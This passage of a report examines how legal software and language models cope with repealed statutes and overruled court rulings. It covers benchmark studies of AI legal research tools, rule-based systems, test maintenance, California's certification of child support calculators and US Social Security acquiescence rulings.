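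Those models are fairly weak, and none averaged more than 5.8 even with the right text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ran the strongest recent models on 500 of the questions, but only with the law in force at the time of the decision. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78 with a search tool and 7.40 from memory, and did not invent any of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory. With the search tool, it averaged at least 7.16 in each of the 17 fields, including narcotics, where nearly all the cases depended on law that has since been repealed. The best current models can evidently apply repealed law well if they are given the date and a collection of laws filtered to match it. The study did not test how well they cope when given the current text by mistake.

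### Choosing the date

A date filter works only if the program uses the right date. Each German question contained one decisive date, which a simple pattern search could extract. A real file might show a contract signed in 2016, a missed payment in 2020 and a lawsuit in 2022. Under the Chinese transitional rules, a dispute about the performance of an old contract can fall under the old law or the Code, depending on when the performance took place. The Code can also apply to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law. Someone has to settle these legal questions before the program can apply the filter.

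The Thai team filtered laws by the date of the court's decision, while the German team used the date of the events. All the judgments in TALD-Bench date from after the Code took effect, so filtering by decision date would have removed the correct law in each of the 25,978 cases that the old statutes governed. The Thai team's method may suit many cases in which the law did not change while they awaited trial, but it would be dangerous as a general rule.

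Court rulings need a different filter from statutes, because a ruling usually applies to earlier events. In the dispute over Jennifer Davis's flat in October 1977, for example, a program that kept only texts from before the events would leave out the House of Lords' judgment of March 1978. The program should use the statute as it stood at the time of the events, but include judgments up to the date of the question, and then remove interpretations that a later court has rejected.

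### Overruled cases in legal research tools

Lawyers in the United States can buy research tools that combine a language model with a large legal database. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools between March and May 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They put about 200 questions to each, including 70 about new developments, overturned cases or differences between jurisdictions. Between 17% and 33% of the tools' responses contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer. GPT-4 without a database did worse. These rates cover every kind of error, so the rate of errors caused by outdated law is lower, but some examples show how retrieval can return an overruled decision.

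In a trial before the formal test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The US Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, more than a year before the product existed. The tool cited another decision that described the standard, not *Casey* itself. No court had overturned that other decision, and the database marked it as sound.

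In the formal test, Lexis+ AI presented a California ruling on searching a driver's car as good law and cited the case that had overruled it as support. It also described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as law, citing the judgment that had struck the ban down. These errors are unsurprising because a court that rejects a rule normally explains the rule at length first, so its judgment will closely resemble a question about the rule and the search will find it. Removing overruled cases from the database would not prevent such errors, because the judgments that overruled them have to stay.

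Westlaw several times stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any source. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that its own database had flagged as no longer good law. If so, this safeguard left the mistaken rule in the answer but removed the citation that a lawyer could have looked up to find that the case had been overruled.

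These results apply to the products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version just after the test, and the models behind such tools have improved greatly since.

Some of these errors may come from misreading judgments rather than failing to find them. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later judgment explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave the models the full text of the later judgment and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B did so 33% of the time or less. GPT-5 was right in 82% of the pairs decided since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882.

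When the question named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 75% of the pairs and wrongly answered no for 55 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for only 42%, although it had named the right case far more often when asked to find it. It answered "unknown" 131 times, so its low score reflects both caution and poor reading. All the models did much better when the question reversed the two cases, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered no every time. The dates alone were enough to answer the reversed question, since an earlier case cannot overrule a later one.

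Zhang and colleagues included only cases that the Court had explicitly overruled, which should be the easiest kind for a model to recognize. Courts more often narrow a precedent or decline to extend it, and a model that misses an explicit overruling is unlikely to recognize those changes reliably.

### Newer models

All of these studies go out of date quickly. The table lists the most capable models or products in each one, but omits *LawShift* and the search agent trained by Fan and colleagues.

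| Study | Law | Strongest models or products tested |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | United States | Three commercial tools from spring 2024 |
| Zhang and colleagues | United States | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Jung and colleagues | Korea | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Prior and colleagues | Germany | ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | China | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |
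| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Thailand | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Gemini 4, GPT-6.1 Sol |

Stronger models have been released since every study except the Thai one, which reports results from November 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73% on overruled cases is a poor guide to how Gemini 4 would perform, though the newer model would very probably do better.

Newer models still favor new law. Huang and colleagues repeated their test without the reminder on the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, and all of these models did worse on cases governed by the old law. At its medium setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.41 on these cases and 0.68 on cases governed by the new law. At its maximum setting, its score on old-law cases fell to 0.33. These old-law scores are much better than those of earlier models, but still far too low for anyone to let the model decide which law applies.

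### Could models follow rulings faster than rule sets?

A rule set changes only when someone encodes the change. Washington State took more than thirteen years to encode one ruling correctly, while a model connected to the court's database could read a judgment on the day it appears. The commercial tools sometimes responded to a change without anyone writing a rule. When a question assumed an old time limit for certain lawsuits, Lexis+ AI corrected the time limit and cited the amended statute.

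None of these studies compared a language model with a rule-based program on the same change, but the German results allow a rough estimate. An uncorrected rule set gets every affected case wrong until someone repairs it, and then gets them all right. A model with filtered texts was right in about 85% of the questions on recent amendments and could start as soon as someone added the new text. Over the first year, the two make equally many errors in the affected cases when:

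```
months until the rule set is corrected = 12 × the model's error rate
```

At an error rate of 15%, this is 1.8 months. For web search, with error rates of 37% to 53%, it is about four to six months. Agencies that took years to correct their software would have made fewer errors in the affected cases by using a model, even one that only searched the web.

However, most cases do not involve the rule that changed. The invented agency in the earlier example makes 100,000 decisions a year, 2% of which depend on an outdated rule. Suppose no one checks its decisions before they take effect. If the agency never corrects the rule, its program makes 2,000 errors a year. A model that gets 15% of the affected cases wrong makes 300 errors, but if it also gets 2% of the other 98,000 cases wrong, it makes another 1,960, for a total of 2,260. To make fewer errors than the outdated program, the model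 would have to be right in at least 98.3% of those other cases. In the Thai study, even the best models reached the court's verdict in at most 92% of answers when given the right sections. Those were difficult, disputed cases, and a model would do much better on routine benefit claims, but an agency should measure how much better before it switches.

The evidence for the speed advantage is also stronger for statutes than for rulings. Most of the favourable results come from collections of statutes with reliable dates for each version. For rulings, a program would need an equally reliable record of which interpretations later courts have rejected, and people would have to keep that record up to date.

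The argument for models is stronger where nobody has written a rule set. About half of JusticeBot's users could not find their problem in its list. A model can attempt almost any question, and for someone with no other source of help, an answer based on dated texts may be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. But when a court changes the law, an agency that uses a rule set can check whether the relevant rule has changed. An agency that uses a model has to ask it a range of questions and check the answers, then repeat this whenever the developer replaces the model.

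## How can an outdated rule be found and corrected in the software?

When a court changes a rule, an agency that uses a rule set can find that rule in the software and replace it, which nobody can do inside a language model. Someone has to notice the ruling, find the rules it affects, suspend them, rewrite them, test the new version, release it and reopen earlier decisions. Researchers have proposed methods for most of these steps since the early 1990s but have rarely measured how well the methods work.

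An invented ruling can show what each step involves. A statute grants a rent benefit to tenants who "live in" their home but does not specify how long a tenant may be away. In 2015, in the case of a tenant, Archer, a court held that anyone who has been away for more than 13 weeks no longer lives there, whatever the reason. The benefit agency's program applies that limit. On 10 March 2026, a higher court decides the case of Bell, who was away for 20 weeks, 15 of them in hospital. The judges hold that weeks in hospital do not count, so Bell still lives at home and qualifies. The wording of the statute stays the same.

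### Noticing the ruling

The usual tool is a citator, an index that lists the later judgments citing each case and flags cases that a court has overruled. If the agency knows which cases its rules rest on, it can ask for an alert on each one. It will then learn of *Bell* if the judges say they are overruling *Archer*.

Judges sometimes depart from a case without mentioning it. To detect this, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Accommodating Change*, suggest running each newly decided case through the program. Given Bell's 20-week absence, the program would conclude that she no longer lives at home, whereas the court held that she does. Each legal issue in their design has its own small set of tests, so a maintainer can see on which issue the two conclusions differ. This would reveal the conflict with *Bell* even though the program has no question about hospitals. But someone has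 to record what the court decided on each issue, not just who won. If Bell had lost because her income was too high, the program and the court would both have refused her, and comparing only the results would have missed the difference in their conclusions about whether she lived at home.

A citator also flags only cases, so it can miss an overruled rule when another case repeats it. The legal research tool described earlier stated an overruled abortion standard by citing a second case that had used it, which the database still marked as sound. If the programmers took the 13 weeks from an office manual, there may be no case for the citator to flag.

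Even the judges deciding a case may disagree about whether it overrules earlier ones. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court's 1991 decision on searching luggage in cars. On their reading, one justice denied that the Court was overruling its earlier cases, while two dissenters insisted that it was. Later courts may also ignore a surprising decision as an aberration. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues therefore recommend attaching a warning to the rule until the legal position is clear.

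Other warning signs are vaguer. A court deciding a case in a different field of law may reject the reasoning behind a rule, or a court may keep the rule but add so many exceptions that little remains of it. If the new view of hospital stays came from a pensions case, an agency that follows only rent cases would miss it. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues doubt that anyone could detect such signs reliably. The two researchers who listed the signs in 1995 also proposed a formula for how much they weaken a precedent, but the formula has not really been tested empirically because the researchers did not explain how to recognise the signs.

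Language models could do some of the reading, but the best one in the 2025 test described earlier got about a quarter of even the explicit overrulings wrong. Newer models should do better.

### Watching the appeals

Suppose nobody notices *Bell*, but the tribunal that hears appeals against the agency's decisions follows it. The agency could then learn of the change from its own defeats. Normally 10% of appeals succeed. The ruling affects 5% of them, and of those 60% now succeed. The overall rate becomes:

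```
95% × 10% + 5% × 60% = 12.5%
```

A manager who saw the rate rise from 10% to 12.5% would probably attribute it to chance, and would be right to do so until the agency had data from many appeals. The agency would need about 950 appeals for a test that detects a real rise of this size 80% of the time and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

The agency can detect an outdated rule much more effectively by grouping appeals according to the rule that decided the case. Within the group for the 13-week rule, the success rate rises from 10% to 60%, so six appeals are enough to detect the change. The agency investigates if three or more of the six succeed, which would happen 1.6% of the time at the old rate and 82% of the time at the new one.

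The improvement is smaller than it looks. Only one appeal in 20 concerns this rule, so the agency has to receive about 120 appeals to get six about it. The agency also doesn't know in advance which rule to watch. If it watches 20 rules of equal size, each with a 1.6% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%. A stricter threshold solves this but somewhat delays detection.

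| How the agency watches | It investigates when | Appeals it must first receive | Chance of any false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All appeals together | 111 of 950 succeed | 950 | 5% |
| 20 rules separately | 3 of 6 on one rule succeed | about 120 | 27% |
| 20 rules separately, stricter | 5 of 10 on one rule succeed | about 200 | 3% |

With 100 appeals a month, the agency would need nine and a half months to detect the change from the overall rate and about two months with the stricter grouped test. An investigation might take a lawyer only an hour of looking for recent judgments, so many agencies could accept the 27%. These figures assume that each group is checked once, and checking again after every new appeal would produce more false alarms.

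The agency also has to group appeals to match the change in the law. The 13-week rule applies to people who were travelling as well as to people in hospital. If half the appeals under it came from travellers, 35% of them would succeed instead of 60%, and the agency would need more appeals to be confident. For this kind of monitoring, the program has to record which rules it used in every decision. A rule-based program can easily do that, but the record doesn't help if the tribunal's results are in another department's files.

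Counting appeals misses the people who never appeal. If one affected person in a hundred appeals, roughly the share known to have complained in the Universal Credit dispute, the agency will have wrongly refused about 600 people by the time it receives six appeals. Counting appeals also misses mistakes in people's favour. The prisoners Washington State released early had no reason to complain, so their appeals would not have exposed the error.

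Nobody appears to have published a trial of such monitoring in a benefit agency. The arithmetic is sound, but how well the monitoring works depends on who appeals, how long the tribunal takes and whether anyone acts on the alarm. The department continued Robodebt even though it could read the tribunal's reasoning in each case it lost.

### Finding the rules that the ruling affects

Once the agency knows about *Bell*, it has to find everything in the program that depends on *Archer*. That is easy only if the programmers recorded where each rule came from. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, who built the British Coal program mentioned earlier, wanted the structure of a program to guarantee this. Under the principle they call isomorphism, every rule comes from one self-contained piece of a source, such as a subsection. One subsection can produce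 several rules, but no rule may combine several sources. For the rent benefit this gives:

```
x qualifies for the benefit
if x lives in the home
source: the statute

x lives in the home
if x has been away for no more than 13 weeks
source: Archer
```

A programmer might instead have written a single rule that pays the benefit if the tenant left no more than 91 days ago. That rule would give the same answers, but a search for *Archer* or "lives in" would not find it.

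In a companion paper, *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) show how naturally experts merge rules in this way. One British pension was for people who had been over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, and a different section set that age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An experienced official would check whether a man was born before 5 July 1883 or a woman before 5 July 1888. If someone encoded that shortcut and the definition of pensionable age later changed, nothing in the rule would show that the change affected it.

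With separate rules, a program can follow the links automatically. The two researchers were developing a "jeopardy tool" that placed a warning triangle on every rule whose source had changed. Their British Coal program used an Act, a set of regulations, a manual for claims inspectors and significant judgments as sources, so a link could start from a ruling as well as a statute. If the programmers had linked the 13-week rule only to the statute, an alert about *Archer* would not lead them to that rule.

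Marek Sergot, who helped write the British Nationality Act program, objected that years of amendment leave many statutes badly organised, and that a program mirroring such a statute will be badly organised too. Bench-Capon and Coenen answered that Parliament will keep amending the badly organised text, and that a programmer who has reorganised it will have to reinterpret it after each amendment. Their answer seems right for a program that has to last, but less so for a small, short-lived one.

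Paul Bratley and colleagues raised an objection that is more serious for court rulings. They argued that a useful program also needs an expert's knowledge of how to interpret vague terms, and that adding this knowledge destroys the match between rules and sources. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that large offices already have this knowledge in written guidance, which programmers can encode separately. This works, but as they acknowledge elsewhere, if the program follows a manual, programmers can't update it until someone revises the manual. After *Bell*, both the manual's editors and the programmers would have to make the change, and either could get it wrong.

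The evidence for isomorphism consists of experience and argument. Three developers, two of whom had never built a legal program, produced the British Coal pilot in six person-months and combined their parts without trouble. This shows that people can build such a program, but nobody tested whether they could update it more quickly or accurately than an ordinary one. Bench-Capon and Coenen wrote that "a single case cannot be a proof" and hoped for experiments. Seventeen years later, *Isomorphism and argumentation* (2009) still described the case for isomorphism as based largely on software engineering considerations. *Accommodating Change* says that the maintenance of such systems seems to have attracted little attention since the 1990s.

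### Suspending the rule

Rewriting and testing the program may take weeks, and it should not go on refusing people in the meantime. The old rule's only error after *Bell* is that it is too strict, so the agency can keep approving tenants who have been away for 13 weeks or less and hold only the refusals based on a longer absence. An official can ask those tenants whether they were in hospital and decide their cases by hand.

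The suspended rule needs a third result, besides yes and no, that sends the case to a person. If the rule were deleted instead, a program that treats whatever it cannot prove as false would refuse every tenant.

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with results of this kind. It advises police forces on whether they may share data under EU law. If no rule applies, it prompts the user for more information. If several rules apply and contradict each other, it records the conflict so that an expert can resolve it and update the rules. The program has no suspended rules, but a case that depends on one should also go to the expert, because more information from the tenant would not settle what the law is.

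Referring contradictions to an expert is worth doing, but it does little to reveal outdated rules. The rent program's rules are consistent with one another until someone changes them. A contradiction would arise if, for example, a programmer added a rule that accepts hospital patients but overlooked an older rule that refuses everyone who has been away for more than 13 weeks. The method would catch that half-finished correction, but not a correction that nobody has started. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions to come from wrongly encoded rules or missing exceptions. They also limit the program to enacted law, partly because case law generally has no single authoritative wording. Bench-Capon and Coenen expected their own algorithms, which check rules without running any cases, to find only some of the contradictions.

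In a fully automated office, nobody sees a warning triangle, so the program must stop instead, and the agency needs officials who can take over the cases.

### Rewriting the rule and dating it

The corrected rule is short:

```
x lives in the home
if x's weeks away, not counting weeks in hospital,
come to no more than 13
source: Bell
```

The program must now ask about hospital stays, so someone has to decide what counts as a hospital. Bell was in an ordinary hospital, and the judges did not mention rehabilitation clinics or nursing homes. Any decision about whether to count those goes beyond the ruling. The agency's lawyers, not the programmer, should make that decision and record it as the agency's own interpretation, so that nobody later mistakes it for the court's.

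The old rule stays in the program, and each version carries the two kinds of dates described earlier.

| Version | Absences it governs | Accepted as the law |
|---|---|---|
| All weeks away count | All since the statute began | Until 9 March 2026 |
| Weeks in hospital do not count | All since the statute began | From 10 March 2026 |

The program chooses a version of the rule based on two dates, the date of the absence and the date for which the user wants to know the law. For an absence in January 2026, an official deciding today gets the new version, while an auditor who enters January 2026 as the second date gets the old one.

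Someone still has to enter the right dates, and official websites help with this for statutes. *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of searching documents that change over time, used British legislation with official notes on what changed and when. In one schedule of the Localism Act 2011, only four of 351 lines differed between the 2012 and 2022 versions, and a note gave the date and the Act responsible. But the newly added text stated an amendment with exactly the new version's date in only 62% of 259 pairs of consecutive versions. Amending statutes can also contain transitional provisions, which specify the cases that stay under the old rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a study of coded rules on which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized, therefore splits the addenda of Korean statutes article by article, so that a program can find the law as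 of a particular date. A judgment like *Bell* has no such addendum. The best measurements of how much dates help come from the language models described earlier, which did much better on German law when a filter supplied the right version.

Models might also rewrite the software's rules. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models produced the new text of a statute from the instructions in an amending act. They matched the official text exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Such instructions usually state which words to replace, so encoding the *Bell* judgment should be harder. Current models are probably better at both tasks, but someone should compare the rewritten rule with the judgment before the agency uses it.

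### Keeping the law beside the code

In the French agencies studied in *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), lawyers write a plain-language specification and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. The programmers sometimes spend hours on the phone with the lawyers because the specification is unclear. If the specification is out of date, a programmer can follow it perfectly and still encode the wrong law, as happened in Australia.

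In Catala, the programming language that the three researchers designed with lawyers, programmers write the code for each paragraph of a statute directly below that paragraph. The code also follows the statute's order. For example, section 121 of the US tax code exempts up to $250,000 of profit from the sale of a home, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. In many languages a programmer would have to test for those couples first, but in Catala the general limit goes under the first paragraph and the higher limit goes under the later one, marked as an exception. If Congress changed the limit for couples, the code to edit would be right below the amended text.

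This arrangement allows automatic checks for changes. The tool catleg works with Catala files and French legislation. Its manual, *cli reference*, lists one command that checks whether any article in a file has expired and another that shows how each article differs from a reference version. An agency could run both every night.

Neither command would react to *Bell*, because the article would still be in force and its text unchanged. The programmers could also paste the judgment above the code, but this would be of limited use because, as Morris (2020) points out in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, a rule from a judgment is usually derived from it rather than contained in it. For example, he cites a 2019 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada about a man born there to foreign spies. The decision establishes that such a person can be a citizen by birth, but the judgment does not express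 this as a short general rule. Someone has to write that rule, and anyone who then checks the code against it is relying on a colleague's summary of the judgment.

Catala still helps with the rewriting. If a ruling adds an exception to an article, a programmer can code the exception separately, without changing the article's code. If two exceptions apply to the same case and the programmer hasn't specified which prevails, the program reports an error and shows where both are in the code.

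The project claims "a high level of assurance regarding the code-law faithfulness", as quoted by COHUBICOL. Part of that assurance is a mathematical proof that the core steps of translating Catala into a running program are correct. But the proof starts from the code, so it cannot show that the code matches the law. People have to check that by reading the two together, and Merigoux and colleagues tested this kind of check in a small study. They showed 18 French law students the code for the start of section 121 after reversing one comparison sign. Seven said they could certify that the code followed the law exactly, and only two of those seven found the mistake.

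The researchers call this very encouraging for people who had never programmed and had only two hours. However, the other five approved code that was wrong. Specialists would presumably do better than these students, who didn't know American tax law, but an agency should not treat a lawyer's signature on the code as proof that it is right.

Catala is part of a movement called Rules as Code, in which governments produce a coded version of their rules alongside the text. *Law at the Speed of AI* traces the practice to New Zealand in 2018 and reports that the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala. The Australian state of New South Wales published its community gaming regulation of 2020 as code, and the state's consumer agency used that code to build a compliance tool. Australian federal agencies have tried the approach in a pilot that is now moving to a permanent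 platform. Rules as Code could make it much faster to update software for new statutes, because the people who draft an amendment can supply its code on the same day. Courts do not publish code with their judgments, so someone else has to write it after a ruling.

### Why the old tests approve the old rule

Programmers normally rerun the regression tests after changing a rule. The rent program has three that concern absence, all written in 2024, when *Archer* was the law.

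| Stored case | Answer stored in 2024 | Old program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away 5 weeks, travelling | Qualifies | Passes | Passes |
| Away 20 weeks, travelling | Does not qualify | Passes | Passes |
| Away 20 weeks, 15 of them in hospital | Does not qualify | Passes | Fails |

The outdated program passes every test, while the correct one fails the third. A programmer who knows nothing about *Bell* would reasonably conclude that the new rule contains a mistake and might restore the old one. Without the third case, both versions would pass, and the tests would not reveal the change.

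The agency therefore has to correct the tests before it corrects the program. Each test should link to its legal source, as each rule does, so that an alert about *Archer* also marks the third case as doubtful. A lawyer then works out the new answer without using the program. Bell's facts make a good additional test because the court has supplied the answer. Cases on either side of the limit, such as 13 and 14 weeks outside hospital, are also useful. The old program should fail at least one of the revised tests, because if it passes them all, they do not test the ruling.

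Bench-Capon and Coenen noted that each part of the program needs cases designed to test it, so an arbitrary collection of past cases is not enough. Software can suggest some of these cases. Morris encoded Canadian copyright rules and had a program search many possible situations for those with the same result as a 2007 Supreme Court decision. It found three, including the actual case. A similar search could find situations close to Bell's, but a lawyer would have to supply the right answers.

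Writing test cases takes lawyers time, and officials in one French administration told Merigoux and colleagues that tight budgets limited the number and quality of those cases. Comparing a program with an existing one is cheaper. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes a replacement for the technology behind France's income tax program. Its developers validated the replacement against the tax authority's private tests. This is the right way to show that the new technology calculates the same tax as the old, but if the old program and its tests shared a legal error, the replacement would pass with the same error.

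The best evidence comes from French family benefits. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole calculation, which rests on 27 articles and various executive orders, and found no discrepancy between their results and those of the official online calculator. They noticed only when they read the calculator's source code that it ignored an exception for families with one child in the overseas territories. Its maintainers then corrected it. Encoding the law a second time from the text thus exposed an error that the test cases missed. This is a single example, and it involved a written exception. Two teams that both relied on the statute would miss *Bell*, because it is not in the statute's text.

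*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* goes further and checks coded rules against records from outside the system. According to the paper, earlier work of this kind mostly graded programs against the researchers' own labels or against another program. For the rent benefit, the tribunal's decisions since 10 March would be an outside record. The agency would have to leave out older decisions that followed *Archer*, or the corrected program would be marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

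### Releasing the correction and reopening old cases

Before releasing the new version, the agency can run it and the old one on last month's applications and compare the results. Only tenants who spent time in hospital should get a different result. If the result changes for someone who was travelling, the programmer has broken something else. The old program never collected information about hospital stays, so staff would have to obtain it for a sample of tenants before making the comparison.

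The correction should then go out at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled batch, as Washington's did. Entering Bell's facts into the live program would show within a minute whether it applies the new rule. Letters, web pages and manuals that mention the 13 weeks also need to be checked.

The program now decides new cases correctly, but the agency had been applying *Archer* since 2015. If the agency recorded which rules it used in each decision, it can list everyone it refused because of a long absence. Australia's employment department could count its cancellations exactly, while Washington could only estimate the number of early releases.

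The list contains travellers as well as hospital patients, and the files show how long people were away but not why. The agency could write to everyone on the list and ask whether they had been in hospital, though people who have moved may never get the letter. The Australian department made people search for old papers, but the agency could instead offer to get the hospital's records with the tenant's consent. The program can calculate the benefit that those who reply should have received, but none of its rules covers the loss to a tenant who lost their flat because the payments stopped.

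## Who should keep the rules current, and what does the law require?

Someone has to be responsible for each step of such a repair, but in the Australian jobseeker case and in Washington State, some steps were not assigned to anyone. In *Public Agility and Change in a Network Environment*, Van Engers and Boer (2011) used the term "rule governance" for everything an organisation does to cope with changes in its rules, and wrote that most large organisations lacked mature rule governance.

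The table sets six measures beside earlier failures that they might have prevented or limited.

| Measure | Earlier failure | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for every rule set | Two Australian teams relied on each other | A change that the owner never hears of |
| Legal sign-off after each relevant ruling | Washington's programmers encoded half of a ruling | A ruling that nobody sends to the lawyer |
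| A stated group of permitted users | Wisconsin judges received scores meant for corrections staff | An outdated rule that the permitted users don't notice |
| A duty to pause when lawfulness is in doubt | Australia went on cancelling payments for about ten months after a warning | A fault that nobody suspects |
| Outside audit | The agency behind Robodebt kept losing at the tribunal without appealing | A change in the law between two audits |
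| Review of past decisions | Few of the people affected by Universal Credit's payday problem had complained | New wrong decisions in the meantime |

An owner needs the power to stop the software and the money to change it. Washington's records manager could request a repair but not schedule it. Free tools for the public may have no owner. Lauritsen and Steenhuis warn that legal programs can become "orphaned", often because nobody budgeted for maintenance at the start. An end date would protect the users of such a tool, because the tool would stop giving answers after that date unless a lawyer renewed it.

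A lawyer should use the judgment to work out the correct answers for a few example cases, then sign off on those answers rather than the code. Calculating one release date by hand under the *King* ruling, for a prisoner who had waited a long time in jail, would have exposed Washington's error in 2003. When a ruling or bill requires no change, the lawyer should sign a statement explaining why. Services Australia decided in 2021 that no change was required, but later had no record of how it had reached that conclusion.

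A statement of permitted users is most useful when another office wants to adopt the program, because that office then has to consider whether its staff have the knowledge the designers assumed users would have. Anyone can try to use a program offered to the public, but the program can ask screening questions and turn away people whose situation it does not cover.

### How California certifies child support calculators

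California's formula for child support is so complicated that judges, lawyers and parents use calculators. Since 1994, *Family Code section 3830* has allowed courts to use only calculators that meet the standards of the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts.

The Judicial Council of California's *Rule 5.275. Standards for computer software to assist in determining support* (2026) requires software to come within 1% of the correct amount in test cases that the council writes and works out itself. An accountant must vouch for the tax calculations, and the developer must report every change to the program. The council's certificate for a program normally lasts one year, but the council can end it early if the tax rules or other provisions on support change. The rule forbids restricting the software to particular professions. It also requires the developer to provide a glossary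 and instructions for entering each figure, which give lay users some of the knowledge they lack.

In 2025 this system caught a rule that had been made outdated by a statute rather than a court ruling. A federal act of 4 July changed income tax retroactively from the start of the year, which affected how much income parents had available for support. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Family Law* (2025), the council's staff told the developers of all five certified calculators on 23 July to submit updated versions by 10 October. Four did, but the fifth, the state's own Department of Child Support Services, replied on 16 October that it would not be ready until January.

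The staff had meanwhile tested the state's existing calculator on 34 cases. Most results were close enough, but in about a tenth, the child support was between 1.1% and 3% too low, or up to $30 short on a correct amount of $1,000 a month. The calculator also gave wrong amounts for parents over 65 and for those with tips, overtime or deductible interest on a car loan.

The council then found that its own rule did not let it revoke the certificate of a developer who did not submit a program for retesting. Courts also had to use the state's calculator in cases involving a local child support agency, because of conditions on federal funding. Judges would have had to use a program that the council knew was wrong or postpone the cases, although four accurate programs were available. The council quickly amended the rule to allow revocation and the use of another calculator. California Child Support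 Services (2025) confirmed that its calculator lost its certificate on 13 December, more than five months after the tax act.

That is slow, but much faster than Australia's response to its amended penalty. Someone was responsible for checking whether a new law affected the software, and could test the answer without relying on the developer.

Parents at home got less protection than the courts. California Child Support Services left the calculator on its website with a notice that visitors could still use it for estimates, but that some tax calculations might be wrong. The notice is far better than a general warning because it explains why and directs visitors to a free certified calculator. But parents who agree on a figure privately may never check it against another program.

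Certification also missed an error of law. When a parent has a low income, the formula produces a range of amounts, and the statute presumes that the lowest applies. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Family Law* (2026), three of the five calculators present the highest amount as the basic result. Rule 5.275 required them to display the range but did not specify which end to treat as the answer. The state's calculator, still uncertified that spring, was right on this point.

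The council's committee acknowledged that nobody can test every scenario and that courts and members of the public sometimes report errors in certified programs. The rule gave staff no express power to order a review after such a report. The committee proposed adding that power from January 2027, along with a requirement to display the lowest amount as the result.

A court ruling could be harder to catch than the tax act. Suppose an appeals court decides that a certain kind of bonus no longer counts as income. The formula stays the same, so every calculator still passes its tests, but users who enter the bonus get the wrong amount. The California Department of Child Support Services' *California Guideline Child Support Calculator User Guide* (2024) warns that a parent, a lawyer and the court may get different results because they make different assumptions about what to enter. The council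 would therefore have to check the instructions on what to enter as well as the arithmetic.

### Telling staff to follow a court

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, has a procedure for responding to court rulings. In the 1980s it often refused to apply appeals court decisions to anyone but the person who had won, much as the Australian department later treated tribunal decisions. According to NOSSCR, an association of people who represent benefit claimants, SSA then established a system of acquiescence rulings. SSA's *What are Acquiescence Rulings (ARs)?* explains that these rulings set out how the agency will apply an appeals court decision that differs from its national policy. They apply only within the court's circuit, the group of states where its decisions are binding.

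SSA's *§ 404.985. Application of circuit court law* lays down the procedure:

1. SSA determines that a decision conflicts with its own interpretation and may require a ruling.
2. It starts identifying pending claims in the circuit that the decision might affect.
3. Within 120 days of receiving the decision, it publishes a ruling that identifies the legal issue and explains how staff should apply the decision. The deadline lapses if the government appeals or if coordination with other agencies takes longer.
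4. It writes to the people whose claims it has identified.
5. Anyone whose claim SSA decided between the court's decision and the published ruling can ask for a new decision. They must show that the ruling could change the result, and can do so with a statement citing the relevant part.

A programmer could work from such a ruling more easily than from the judgment, because the agency's lawyers have already decided how broadly the decision applies. The program would also need to know which circuit the claimant lives in.

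SSA can still dispute the court's view, but only under certain conditions, such as when a later Supreme Court decision casts doubt on the ruling. It must also publish a notice explaining why it is contesting the issue again. In each disputed claim, staff must record how they would have decided it under the court's standard, and SSA keeps a list of the people affected so that it knows whom to pay if it loses again. A similar duty for tribunal decisions would have forced the managers of Robodebt either to openly challenge the decisions they lost or to change the program.

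The weakness is the delay before an acquiescence ruling is published. SSA's *Social Security Rulings and Acquiescence Rulings* (2016) tells decision-makers to apply the agency's own interpretation unless there is an acquiescence ruling. At the invented agency that makes 1,800 wrong decisions a year under an outdated rule, a 120-day delay means about 590 wrong decisions. The real delay can be far longer. An appeals court decided *Earley v. Commissioner of Social Security* in 2018, but the acquiescence ruling on it dates from 2024. SSA's *Earley Acquiescence Ruling* (2025) includes a letter for telling a claimant that the ruling has reversed an earlier refusal, by which time the claimant may have waited years for a disability benefit.

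SSA also decides for itself whether a court decision conflicts with its policy. NOSSCR advises representatives generally not to cite court cases to the agency's judges. When a helpful court decision has no acquiescence ruling, it advises them to argue that the decision is consistent with SSA policy. If this advice is sound, the agency's own documents carry more weight in its hearings than court decisions do.

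### What a register reveals

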